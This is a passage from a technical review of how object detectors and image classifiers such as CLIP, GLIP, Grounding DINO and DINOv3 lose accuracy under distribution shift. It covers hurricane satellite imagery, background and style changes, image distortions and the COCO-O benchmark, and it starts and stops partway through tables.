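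| Hurricane Florence | 34.5 → 8.6 | 36.5 → 12.0 | 39.3 → 17.4 | 40.8 → 19.0 |
| Hurricane Michael | 18.6 → 6.5 | 20.6 → 7.6 | 24.2 → 9.3 | 23.9 → 10.2 |
| Hurricane Harvey | 25.1 → 3.7 | 31.4 → 4.9 | 31.0 → 7.7 | 29.2 → 7.0 |
| Hurricane Matthew | 1.5 → 0.3 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 3.3 → 1.2 | 3.7 → 1.3 |

Outside the dry zone, every detector lost more than a third of its home score, and Faster R-CNN lost 93% on the American floods. All the images are satellite views, so a detector can fail badly even when the change is smaller than the one from a car's view to a living room.

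Smaller changes of viewpoint can reduce accuracy further. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) cites earlier findings that detectors for drone footage lose accuracy as the viewing angle changes, and that models trained on satellite images taken from directly overhead do worse on images taken at an angle.

Some of the home scores are too low for the percentages to mean much. On Hurricane Matthew, the best home detector scored only 3.7, which Al-Emadi and colleagues suspect is due to noisy labels and unbalanced classes. The home scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the split into training and test images balances the classes but ignores location, so pictures of neighbouring streets could end up in both sets.

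### What changes between two hurricanes

Al-Emadi and colleagues describe the change between places as covariate shift, but the proportion of damaged buildings changes too. In the training images, 21% of labelled buildings are damaged for Florence, 35% for Michael, 50% for Harvey and 82% for Matthew. A detector trained on Matthew may therefore label too many buildings as damaged in Florence, where most are not. Damaged buildings can also look different from one storm to the next, because the "damaged" label combines minor damage, major damage and complete destruction.

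Part of the loss comes from imprecise boxes. On the American floods, Grounding DINO trained in India lost 54% of its home score at an IoU of 0.5, where loose boxes still count, and 80% at 0.75. It often labelled roughly the right area correctly but did not fit the box closely to the building's outline. Differences in the size, shape or spacing of houses could cause this. An aid agency that only needs to know which streets are damaged might tolerate loose boxes, so the 54% loss would be more relevant to it.

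Al-Emadi and colleagues analysed the mistakes that three of the tropical detectors made in the dry zone of the climate collection. Wrong class names lowered the detectors' scores the most. The second-largest source of error was missed objects for Faster R-CNN and false alarms on background for Grounding DINO and GLIP. This resembles the camera-trap results, in which animals were easier to find than to identify.

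The direction of the move matters here too. A Grounding DINO trained on the temperate zone scored 11.4 in the dry zone, slightly above the 10.8 of the one trained there. But the one trained on the dry zone scored only 6.9 in the temperate zone, against 13.1 for the one trained there. The dry zone has about a third as many labelled training objects as either of the other zones, so its detectors may have had too few examples. Training on all three zones together raised the dry-zone score to 13.8, which supports that explanation.

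On the flood images, Grounding DINO trained in America came closer to matching a locally trained detector when tested abroad than Grounding DINO trained in India did. The detector trained in America scored 3.3 on Indian images, about half the 6.7 scored by the one trained in India. The detector trained in India scored 10.8 on American images, about a third of the 31.3 scored by the one trained in America. Comparing only the raw scores of 3.3 and 10.8 would suggest the opposite, but both detectors scored lower on Indian images than on American ones.

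Al-Emadi and colleagues also trained detectors on every place at once, including the one used for testing. Grounding DINO trained on all four hurricanes scored 40.4, 24.7, 32.2 and 3.0, close to the scores of the four separate home detectors. With suitable training images, one detector can therefore handle all four storms about as well as four specialised ones. This means that the best single model's combined error, a term in the error bound from the first section, does not cause the drop.

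Training on images from several other places can partly make up for missing local ones. GLIP trained on Michael, Harvey and Matthew together scored 30.7 on Florence, compared with 26.3 for the best detector trained on just one of them. For Harvey, however, training on the other three storms gave 7.8, worse than training on Michael alone (9.0). An operator therefore can't tell in advance whether combining storms will help with the next hurricane. The combined sets also contain more images, so the gain on Florence may come from quantity as well as variety.

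### Whether the text-prompted detectors held up better

Grounding DINO and GLIP were usually the most accurate detectors in new settings. Al-Emadi and colleagues suggest that a design meant for recognizing unfamiliar classes may also help in unfamiliar places. They fine-tuned both models on images from the source region before testing them, so the results don't measure how well either model would do without fine-tuning, given only a text prompt such as "damaged building".

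The American flood images provide the clearest sign of extra robustness. DINO and GLIP both use a Swin-L backbone, and after training on Indian images they scored almost the same on Indian test images, at 30.8 and 30.7. On the American images, however, GLIP scored 11.9 and DINO only 4.3. As a rough estimate of effective robustness, a straight line fitted to the four detectors that are not text-prompted predicts about 4.1 for a model with GLIP's score on Indian images. GLIP did nearly 8 points better than its prediction, and Grounding DINO did about 6 points better than its own.

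The advantage is much smaller elsewhere. On Hurricane Florence, the same calculation gives GLIP less than 1 point and Grounding DINO a little over 1, so their higher scores there are about what one would expect from their higher home scores. The exact figures are unreliable because the line was fitted to only four detectors and GLIP's home score on Florence lies well outside their range. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of broad pretraining from that of the models' design.

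Training on local images usually mattered more than the choice of model. In seven of the nine places, a Faster R-CNN trained on local images beat the average score of every kind of detector trained elsewhere, including both text-prompted ones. On the American floods, the local Faster R-CNN scored 25.5, compared with 11.9 for GLIP. The two exceptions were the tropical and dry zones, where Grounding DINO trained elsewhere did better.

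## CLIP and the claim that web-scale pretraining gives robustness

The satellite tests did not settle how much broad pretraining helps a detector in a new place. Much of the wider belief in pretraining goes back to CLIP, the image-and-text model that did poorly on wildlife cameras until researchers fine-tuned it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP stayed accurate on unusual images that an earlier model misclassified, although the two models had the same score on the ordinary test. CLIP is a classifier and draws no boxes, so this result applies to detectors only indirectly.

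### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, so nobody had to draw boxes or choose labels from a list. To cover many subjects, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each one.

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns text into a list of the same length. Contrastive training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list has a high cosine similarity to the list for its own caption and a low one to the lists for other pictures' captions.

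Suppose a training batch contains photographs of a builder, a heron and a bag of crisps, each with its caption. The encoders might give these similarities:

| Photograph | "a builder in a hard hat" | "a heron by a lake" | "an open bag of crisps" | Probability of the right caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Heron | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 88% |
| Crisps | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 57% |

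To get the probabilities, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a number t, which it learns during training and which is 10 in this example. It then raises e to each result and divides by the total for the row. For the builder, this gives e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e²), or 0.67. The loss, which training tries to reduce, does the same calculation along the rows and down the columns:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{t s_{ji}}}\right]$$

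N is the number of pairs and s_ij is the similarity of photograph i and caption j. The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for a photograph, and the right-hand one is that of picking the right photograph for a caption. The loss for these three pairs is 0.36, compared with 1.10 for random guessing and nearly zero for a perfect match. The crisps photograph is too similar to the builder's caption, so the next update pushes those two apart the most. A real CLIP batch has 32,768 pairs, which gives more than a billion pairings.

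This procedure doesn't label which part of a picture the caption describes. In the small batch above, the lake alone is enough to match the heron picture to its caption. A batch of thousands will contain other lakes, so matching depends more on the bird itself. But if herons on the web nearly always stand in water, the water still helps CLIP find the right caption.

To classify a new image, a user writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of a hard hat" and "a photo of a cap", and CLIP picks the best match. Adding a label requires another caption but no further training. The wording of the captions affects accuracy. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting "A photo of a" before the label, and another 3.5 points by averaging 80 different wordings. Some labels are also ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another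 for the machine, and the word "crane" alone could refer to either.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

The best zero-shot CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images. ResNet-101, an ordinary classifier trained on those images, scored the same. Radford and colleagues then compared the two models on other datasets that use ImageNet's classes.

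The table also includes Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, one of the strongest ImageNet models in 2021, which also trained on a large collection of extra images. The ResNet-101 scores come from *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, and the others come from Radford and colleagues.

| Test images | What they show | ResNet-101 | Noisy Student | Zero-shot CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | the standard test | 76.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
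| ImageNetV2 | a replica of the standard test | 64.3% | 80.2% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | art and other renditions | 37.7% | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | objects at odd angles, on varied backgrounds | 32.6% | 68.5% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 47.6% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 84.9% | 77.2% |

CLIP beat ResNet-101 on every variant, but some of these differences are better evidence of robustness than others. ImageNetV2 comes closest to a like-for-like comparison because it has the same classes and the same kind of photograph as the original ImageNet. ResNet-101's accuracy fell 12 points on it, and CLIP's fell 6.

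The 74-point difference on ImageNet-A arose partly because its makers kept photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. ResNet-101 is a larger version of the same design, so it was likely to misclassify many of them too. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, which helps to explain why CLIP scored higher on it than on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues also suspect that CLIP's training images included a lot of creative work, so CLIP may have been trained on art similar to that in ImageNet-R.

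ObjectNet is the most relevant variant for a camera that moves to a new scene, because its makers deliberately varied the background, rotation and viewpoint. CLIP's 40-point lead on ObjectNet is the best evidence in this comparison that its robustness could be useful in practice. CLIP can't have memorized the ObjectNet photographs, because they were newer than its training data.

The comparison with Noisy Student is much closer. Noisy Student was more accurate than CLIP on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. CLIP was only 4 points more accurate on ObjectNet, but it scored 12 points lower on ImageNet, so it has more effective robustness on ObjectNet, meaning accuracy beyond what its ImageNet score predicts. But Noisy Student was the better choice for photographs like those in ImageNetV2, even in 2021.

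OpenAI says CLIP narrows the "robustness gap", the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted images, by up to 75%. OpenAI suggests ordinary models "cheat" by learning patterns specific to the benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam papers. The claim applies to zero-shot use. Most of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues used CLIP's features to train a classifier on ImageNet images.

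None of these tests requires a model to find a small object, fit a box to it or ignore everything else in view. A text-prompted detector such as OWLv2 can use what a model like CLIP has learned, but it can also miss objects or raise false alarms, which are errors that ImageNet tests don't measure.

### Captions or the images themselves

CLIP differed from ResNet-101 in several ways at once, so comparing them could not show why CLIP was more robust. One possible explanation was that CLIP learned from captions. A caption such as "a heron by a lake" has separate words for the bird and the background, which might help a model tell them apart.

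In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this by training two ResNet-50 models on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, one with captions using CLIP's method and the other with ordinary class labels. The captions were the photographs' original titles, descriptions and tags, which the researchers could recover because many ImageNet images came from Flickr.

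Training on captions didn't make the model more robust. Both types of model showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on its variants, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. The version trained on captions was also less accurate on ImageNet, with 31.5% compared with 48.7% for the other type.

These captions might have been too few to teach a model much about language. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with OpenAI's text encoder, which was already trained on 400 million captions. This improved accuracy on ImageNet but added no effective robustness.

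They then tried the opposite experiment, keeping varied images but removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. They first trained a model on the images alone, by having it match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them labels for about 1.7 million images, and trained an ordinary classifier on those.

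| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on the shifted tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The alternative had about as much effective robustness as CLIP, even though it used no language model and had labels for only 11% of the images. The labels came from captions, so training still relied on text, but the model didn't need to learn from full sentences to become robust.

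Fang and colleagues also found little support for the other explanations:

- **The contrastive loss.** Several other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet images, gave little or no effective robustness.
- **The wording of the prompts.** In more than a hundred experiments, some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses would have had the same effect.
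- **The number of images.** Earlier studies had trained models on random subsets of the same data. Models with fewer images were less accurate but had the same effective robustness.

The remaining explanation was the kind of images in the training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help indirectly, by letting researchers use varied images without labelling each one. Diversity also explains why a larger collection can still help in practice. Searching the web for 500,000 different terms brings in new kinds of picture, whereas using all of ImageNet instead of a random sample of it does not.

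The experiments support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. They show that training on Flickr images instead of ImageNet images makes a model more robust. But the two collections differ in many ways, and Fang and colleagues didn't vary diversity on its own. Their models were also far less accurate than OpenAI's best CLIP, so applying the result to CLIP assumes the same trends hold at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) describes the argument for diverse data but calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

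An earlier experiment by Radford and colleagues suggests that specific content matters as well as general variety. They trained one model on YFCC photographs and another on an equally large sample of CLIP's web data. Their average zero-shot scores over a large set of tests were almost the same, 29.6% and 30.0%, but the scores on individual subjects were not:

| Zero-shot test | Trained on YFCC | Trained on CLIP's web data |
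| --- | --- | --- |
| Flower species | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| Bird species | 19.9% | 4.5% |
| Car models | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| Actions in videos | 22.9% | 32.0% |

Radford and colleagues suspect that YFCC has more pictures of flowers and birds because photographers like them, and that the web data has more pictures of cars. Someone choosing a pretrained model for ceiling cameras might therefore want to know how many overhead views were in its training data, as well as the total number of images.

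### Whether the test images were already familiar

CLIP's 400 million training images may include some of the test images. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of images in 35 test collections, then compared accuracy on each full collection with accuracy on the images that had no detected duplicate. On average, 3.2% of a collection's images had a near-duplicate in the training data. The duplicates raised accuracy on the full collection by more than 0.1 percentage points in only a few cases, and the largest increase was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs.

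Duplicates therefore explain very little of CLIP's performance, assuming the search found most of them. But training images can help without being copies of test images. A model trained on a thousand sketches of violins should easily recognize a new one, even if it differs from all of them.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports a stricter test. The researchers removed web images until none was more similar to a test image than the closest ImageNet training image was. For example, if a test image were a sketch of a violin and the closest ImageNet image were a photograph of a violin, they would remove any web image that resembled the sketch more closely than the photograph did.

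The models trained on the remaining images lost little performance and did far better on the shifted tests than ImageNet-trained models with matching performance. Training images that closely resemble the test images therefore can't fully explain CLIP's advantage.

However, the result doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. Removing the nearest matches to a violin sketch can leave many sketches of other things in the training data, and these may teach a model how drawings relate to real objects. To find out, researchers would have to compare models trained with and without whole styles, rather than just the closest images.

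MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, gives some idea of how CLIP performs on a style of image that is almost absent from its training data. Radford and colleagues searched that data and found hardly any images that looked like those in MNIST. Zero-shot CLIP read 88.4% of the digits correctly, while a very simple classifier trained on the raw pixels of labelled digits got 92.5%. OpenAI puts human accuracy at 99.75%.

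The comparison is a little unfair because CLIP had no labelled digits to learn from, but the result is still striking for such an easy task. Radford and colleagues say that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of models failing on unfamiliar data. Instead, it relies on a training set so large and varied that most data should be familiar, and they call the hope that all data will be familiar "naive". Zero-shot CLIP was also weak on satellite images, German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car.

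A sketch is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on ImageNet photographs, but much less so for CLIP, which was trained on a large part of the web. CLIP's high score on the sketch variant of ImageNet is therefore good evidence that it can classify sketches, but weaker evidence that it will work on images from a factory camera, which resemble little on the web.

### Birds on the wrong background

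The Waterbirds dataset allows the direct test of background that the camera-trap studies lacked, because its makers put each bird on either land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives OpenAI's CLIP the following scores for telling waterbirds from landbirds:

| Bird | On water | On land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | 90.5% | 99.1% |

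Moving the waterbirds from water to land raised CLIP's error from 12% to 30%, and moving the landbirds from land to water raised it from 1% to nearly 10%. CLIP therefore uses the background even without training on this dataset. Radford and colleagues had warned that a zero-shot model can rely on a misleading pattern if the pattern also appears in its pretraining data, and photographs of ducks on the web probably show a lot of water.

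CLIP was more sensitive to the background than a related model, CLIPpy, even though CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and CLIPpy on 12 million. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that less data is better.

Artificial combinations of bird and background can look odd, and this oddness may itself cause some errors. CounterAnimal (2024) uses real photographs instead. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as covering 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation site iNaturalist, all of which are also ImageNet classes. One part shows the animals in typical surroundings and the other in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass.

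CLIP models do worse on the part of CounterAnimal that shows animals against unusual backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) plots the results for the CLIP models in the original CounterAnimal tests, and each one lost more than 5 points. This is evidence against a broad claim that web-scale pretraining makes models unaffected by the scene. How much of the loss the background causes is less clear, because the two parts contain different photographs of different animals. A polar bear on grass may also be further away or partly turned from the camera.

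The 2025 paper tested this with OCCAM, a method that masks out the background before the model classifies the animal. If the background caused the whole loss, masking it should have closed the gap. For two of the strongest CLIP models, the gap hardly changed, staying at around 10 points for one and 6 for the other. The researchers conclude that the background can't be the only cause for these models.

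*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers hid groups of pixels in each image and measured how CLIP's prediction changed, to find which parts of the image it relied on. They attribute most of the errors on CounterAnimal to changes in viewpoint and in the animal's apparent size, and to confusion between similar species. They built a benchmark, COVAR, that varies these factors for each kind of object, and used it to test 18 versions of CLIP.

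These replies dispute the cause of the loss, but they don't show that CLIP is more robust. A camera in a new place will usually have a different angle, distance and background, so an operator would see the loss whichever cause is correct. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Masking the background could reduce the kind of error that Waterbirds measures, but it won't fix errors caused by an unfamiliar angle.

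CLIP may still be better than ordinary classifiers at ignoring some misleading cues. *From What to How* (2025) tested models on images that contain something associated with a class but not the class itself. CLIP handled these images better than linear classifiers did, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. But CLIP did much worse when a class name had two meanings, as with "crane", or when a picture contained misleading text. Ambiguous names don't affect an ordinary classifier in the same way, because it doesn't use the text of its labels. On a building site, a poster with the words "hard hat" could plausibly mislead a model like CLIP even if nobody in view is wearing one.

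### Damaged images and rendered scenes

The tests so far use pictures of different things, but a new camera can also produce worse pictures of the same things, with more blur, noise or shadow. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepBench to test this kind of change. In DeepBench, a language model selects distortions from a fixed list to suit a description of where an image classifier will be used. These include rain and motion blur for driving, and cloud for satellite images.

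Koddenbrock and colleagues compared a large version of CLIP with smaller versions of SigLIP and ALIGN, two Google models that also learned from image-text pairs. They used all three without further training. In the table, "relative error" is a model's error on distorted images divided by CLIP's, averaged over the types of distortion. A value of 2 means the model made about twice as many errors as CLIP.

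| Task | CLIP, clean images | SigLIP, clean images | ALIGN, clean images | SigLIP, relative error | ALIGN, relative error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road users | 74% | 80% | 86% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Food | 86% | 53% | 65% | 2.21 | 1.92 |
| Manufactured objects | 80% | 71% | 80% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Types of medical scan | 97% | 59% | 71% | 3.42 | 2.64 |
| Facial expressions | 60% | 58% | 65% | 1.14 | 1.20 |
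| Satellite scenes | 85% | 76% | 75% | 1.77 | 1.75 |

CLIP made the fewest errors on distorted images in all six tasks, and Koddenbrock and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness. But in several tasks, CLIP was already much more accurate on clean images. SigLIP's relative error on medical scans was 3.42, even though the distortions added about as much error to SigLIP as to CLIP, because SigLIP was worse at the task to begin with. The measure of effective robustness is meant to prevent this confusion between accuracy and robustness.

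On road users, by contrast, ALIGN lost more accuracy than CLIP when the images were distorted. It was 12 points more accurate than CLIP on clean images, but slightly less accurate on distorted ones. An operator who compared the two models on clear daytime pictures would have chosen ALIGN, which might then have done worse than CLIP in the rain. The test used images already cropped around each car, person, tram or truck, so it doesn't show how often a detector would miss road users.

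The researchers also compared versions of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on the same data. Accuracy on clean satellite images ranged from 70% to 87%, and relative errors also varied widely, so web-scale pretraining doesn't give every model the same reliability. One of the smaller versions was the most accurate on clean images of road users, so larger versions weren't always better. Higher image resolution seems to help, as it lowered the error on distorted images in all six tasks, although a summary in the paper says the opposite.

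One part of DeepBench could help an operator who has no labelled images, because it counts how often distorting a picture changes a model's answer. In these tests, more frequent changes usually went with lower accuracy. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would look stable, so this count can't replace labelling some images from the site. Artificial distortions are also an imperfect substitute for a real move to a new site. Taori and colleagues found that methods that help with artificially altered images often don't help with natural shifts.

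Computer-generated scenes let researchers change one thing at a time, such as the camera angle. For the master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) rendered 3D objects with different viewpoints, materials, lighting and backgrounds, with and without fog. ResNet-50's accuracy fell drastically on these images, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 were much more robust. Both DINO models learned from large image collections without captions, so their results fit the view that a model can become robust without language.

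Since the 2021 claim, captions have stopped being the obvious reason to expect a foundation model to be robust, but newer models trained without them still have clear weaknesses. In these results, even DINOv2 and DINOv3 did badly when the camera looked straight down on an object, as a supermarket's ceiling camera does on people directly below it.

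## Pretrained and text-prompted detectors on changed backgrounds and styles

The CLIP tests covered only classifiers. Mao, Chen and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors on *COCO-O*, which keeps COCO's 80 object classes but replaces its everyday photographs with pictures such as cartoons and tattoos.

### Six kinds of unusual picture

The researchers found the images by typing combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" into search engines. They named several objects because a search for "cartoon + dog" mostly returns pictures of one large, centred dog. The collection has 6,782 images and 26,624 labelled boxes, in six groups: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts (such as origami and toys), cartoons, tattoos and sketches.

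A standard Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained on COCO's photographs, scored 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O. (Unless stated otherwise, detection scores in this section use COCO's main metric, out of 100.) On COCO-O, it scored highest in bad weather (25.1), where objects keep most of their detail, and lowest on sketches (9.8), which lack colour and texture.

To see whether this loss is unusual for a detector of its accuracy, Mao and colleagues calculated effective robustness (ER). They fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 older detectors, which gave a slope of 0.45:

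$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}}(f) - 0.45 \times \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}(f)$$

For the Faster R-CNN, the line predicts a score of 0.45 × 37.4 = 16.8, so its effective robustness is 16.4 − 16.8, or about −0.4. An effective robustness of zero means a detector lost the typical 55% of its score, so the Faster R-CNN's 56% loss is normal for an older detector.

### Backbones, heads and training data

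Mao and colleagues then changed one part of this detector at a time. The "neck" in the table is the set of layers that combines the backbone's features at different scales. The "head" predicts the classes and boxes.

| Version of Faster R-CNN | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Larger backbone (ResNet-101) | 39.4 | 19.1 | +1.4 |
| Newer transformer backbone (PVTv2-B2) | 45.6 | 24.9 | +4.3 |
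| Most robust head tested | 40.0 | 18.6 | +0.6 |
| Different neck (NAS-FPN) | 38.0 | 15.1 | −2.0 |
| No pretraining | 37.2 | 16.1 | −0.7 |
| Backbone pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 38.9 | 18.7 | +1.2 |
| Whole detector pretrained on Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 | +0.3 |

Changing the backbone made the most difference. The most robust head added only about 1 point of effective robustness, and replacing the standard neck with NAS-FPN raised the COCO score but lowered the COCO-O score.

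Pretraining on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet photographs had almost no effect on robustness, and pretraining on the larger version of ImageNet helped more. Pretraining on Objects365 added 2.9 points on COCO-O, but the line relating COCO scores to COCO-O scores predicts 2.1 of those points from the higher COCO score alone.

DETR, a transformer-based detector that does not use reference boxes, scored 42.0 on COCO and 17.1 on COCO-O, for an effective robustness of −1.8. Mao and colleagues suspect that it relies on where objects usually appeared in its training images, but they do not establish the cause.

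Changes to the training images helped too. One method, MixUp, blends two training images into one. Removing it from the training of YOLOX-S, a small, fast detector, lowered the COCO-O score from 19.8 to 17.7, while removing random colour changes lowered it by only 0.3 points. Training for longer did not consistently improve robustness.

Redrawing Faster R-CNN's training photographs in other visual styles raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 20.4, a larger gain than most in the table, but lowered its COCO score by 0.7 points. This method makes the training images more like paintings and drawings, so it may help less with images from a new camera. Training one detector to resist adversarial perturbations lowered its score from 42.0 to 31.0 on COCO and from 18.7 to 13.7 on COCO-O.

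### EVA, DINOv3 and other large pretrained models

Changing single parts of a detector brought small gains compared with large-scale pretraining. The first five rows below come from Mao and colleagues' comparison of 53 of the strongest detectors available. The last three rows come from *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced the vision model that Fergus used for wildlife.

| Detector | Data beyond COCO and ordinary ImageNet? | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
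| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, Swin-B backbone | no | 51.9 | 25.5 | +2.2 |
| ViTDet-H | no | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.9 |
| DINO, Swin-L backbone | yes | 58.5 | 42.1 | +15.8 |
| GLIP-L | yes | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 |
| EVA | yes | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | yes | 65.4 | 63.7 | +34.3 |
| PEspatial with DETA | yes | 65.3 | 64.0 | +34.7 |
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | yes | 65.6 | 66.4 | +36.8 |

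The Cascade Mask R-CNN and GLIP-L had nearly the same score on COCO, but GLIP-L scored almost twice as high on COCO-O. Similarly, ResNet-101 and CLIP scored the same on ImageNet but very differently on other tests. EVA, a model with about a billion parameters, had the highest score in the 2023 comparison, and its score fell only 10% from COCO to COCO-O. The score of ViTDet-H, the most robust detector trained without extra data, fell 42%.

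Mao and colleagues warn that the large models may have trained on images like those in COCO-O. The test images came from web searches, and much of the data for large-scale pretraining also comes from the web. The same caution applies to CLIP's high score on sketches.

The researchers froze the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 backbone, so its weights stayed fixed, and trained a much smaller detector on its features, using photographs from Objects365 and then COCO. The detector's training data included no labelled boxes from sketches or tattoos, so any knowledge of those styles probably came from the backbone. This agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding that the backbone matters most.

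Freezing the backbone may have helped to preserve what it learned in pretraining. But DINOv3 is also much larger than its competitors, so the comparison can't separate the effect of freezing from that of size. EVA-02 has only 300 million parameters and scored less than 3 points lower on COCO-O. *DINOv3* describes smaller versions of the model, which would need less compute to run on many cameras, but the detection score in the table is for the largest.

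DINOv3's detector scored slightly higher on COCO-O than on COCO, but COCO-O may be easier in ways unrelated to style, so this doesn't show that style has no effect on the detector. COCO-O images have about four labelled objects each, compared with about seven in COCO. When Mao and colleagues removed some of the single-object images, the scores of two older detectors hardly changed, but this did not test the effect of crowding in general. COCO-O also has no training images of its own, so there is no detector trained on it to show how high a score is possible, as there was for the driving and satellite datasets.

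### How a text-prompted detector replaces the class list

GLIP, a text-prompted detector, stood out in *COCO-O* among detectors with similar COCO scores. *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tested how well three other text-prompted detectors, OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO, perform on unusual images.

A detector with a fixed class list stores a set of numbers, or weights, for each class. It scores a box by comparing the box's features z with the weights w_k for class k. A text-prompted detector instead compares them with e(c), a text encoder's output for the class name c. In simplified form, the two scores are:

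$$s_k = \sigma(w_k \cdot z + b_k) \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_c = \sigma\big(a\cos(z, e(c)) + b\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Training determines the values of w_k, b_k, a and b. The weights w_k exist only for classes in the training labels, but the text encoder can produce e(c) for any name.

Suppose a is 40 and b is −10, and a box contains a yellow cap. Its features have a similarity of 0.30 to "cap", 0.27 to "hard hat" and 0.15 to "bucket", so the scores are 0.88, 0.69 and 0.02. If the user lists all three names, the detector labels the box "cap". If the user lists only "hard hat", the detector wrongly labels the box "hard hat", because 0.69 is above the threshold of 0.5.

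OWL-ViT, an earlier version of the OWLv2 model that Choi and Greer tested on helmets, follows this scheme closely. It starts with an image encoder and a text encoder pretrained on captioned images, like CLIP's. The image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes features for each one, taking the rest of the picture into account. OWL-ViT predicts one box from each patch's features, omitting the step in which a classifier would combine them all into a single output. It compares each patch's features with the text encoder's output for every name in the prompt. Further training on images with labelled boxes adjusts both encoders and teaches the model where to place the boxes.

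In OWL-ViT, the words affect only the final comparison. Grounding DINO uses them earlier. It is based on the DINO detector from the satellite tests, a relative of DETR that reached 63.2 on COCO after pretraining on Objects365, according to *DINO* (2022). Grounding DINO adds the text in three stages:

1. It computes features for the image and the prompt, then lets each set of features influence the other.
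2. It selects the parts of the image that best match any of the words, and uses them as starting points for boxes.
3. It refines each box over several layers, using both the image and the text, and scores it against the words.

Adding "cap" to a prompt can therefore change both where Grounding DINO looks for a hard hat and which label it assigns, so the wording and length of the prompt matter more. *SAM 3* (2025), which introduced a newer text-prompted model from Meta, reports that Grounding DINO did much better when given many phrases at once than when given one at a time.

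SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time, so when the prompt is "hard hat", it cannot label a cap as "cap" instead. Its training therefore includes phrases for things that are absent from an image, some of them chosen because they are easily confused with what is there. The model's score for judging whether a named object was anywhere in the image, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.44 without such phrases to 0.68 with 30 per image.

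### Text-prompted detectors on COCO-O

Chhipa and colleagues tested their three models without training them on COCO-O. They prompted each model with only the classes present in the image, which inflates the scores because the model can't falsely detect an absent class. The table compares their results with Mao and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN, which had to choose from all 80 classes.

| Images | Faster R-CNN | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
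| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO photographs | 37.4 | 26.4 | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| Bad weather | 25.1 | 19.5 | 37.9 | 33.7 |
| Paintings | 23.3 | 24.5 | 36.0 | 42.3 |
| Handicrafts | 16.3 | 12.3 | 23.1 | 39.6 |
| Cartoons | 13.9 | 17.2 | 18.4 | 47.5 |
| Tattoos | 10.1 | 7.7 | 10.1 | 41.1 |
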